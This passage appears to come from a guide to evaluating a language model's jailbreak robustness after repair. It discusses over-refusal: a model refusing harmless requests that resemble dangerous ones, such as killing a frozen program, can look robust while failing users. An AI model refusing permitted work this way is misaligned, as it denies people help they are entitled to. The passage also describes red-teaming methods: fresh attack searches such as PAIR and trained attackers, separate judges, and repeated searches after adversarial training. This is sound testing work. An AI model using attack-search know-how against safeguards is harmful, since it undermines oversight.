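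The next step is to run a different attack method, such as PAIR or a trained attacker, from scratch against the repaired model. It might find weaknesses that the grid or its mutator can't reach. A separate judge should also score the results. In *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacker and its target in turn, one classifier supplied the training reward and scored the main results, so the researchers rescored the same models with two other judges.

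A tester should expect the new searches to find more attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research on language-model classifiers in which adversarial training worked better on larger models, but attacks remained easy to find. If the tester trains on the new attacks, the next evaluation needs another new search.

Finally, the tester has to check for over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request would pass all the attack tests. The check should use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model refused 5% of them before the repair and 30% afterwards, some of its apparent robustness comes from over-refusal.
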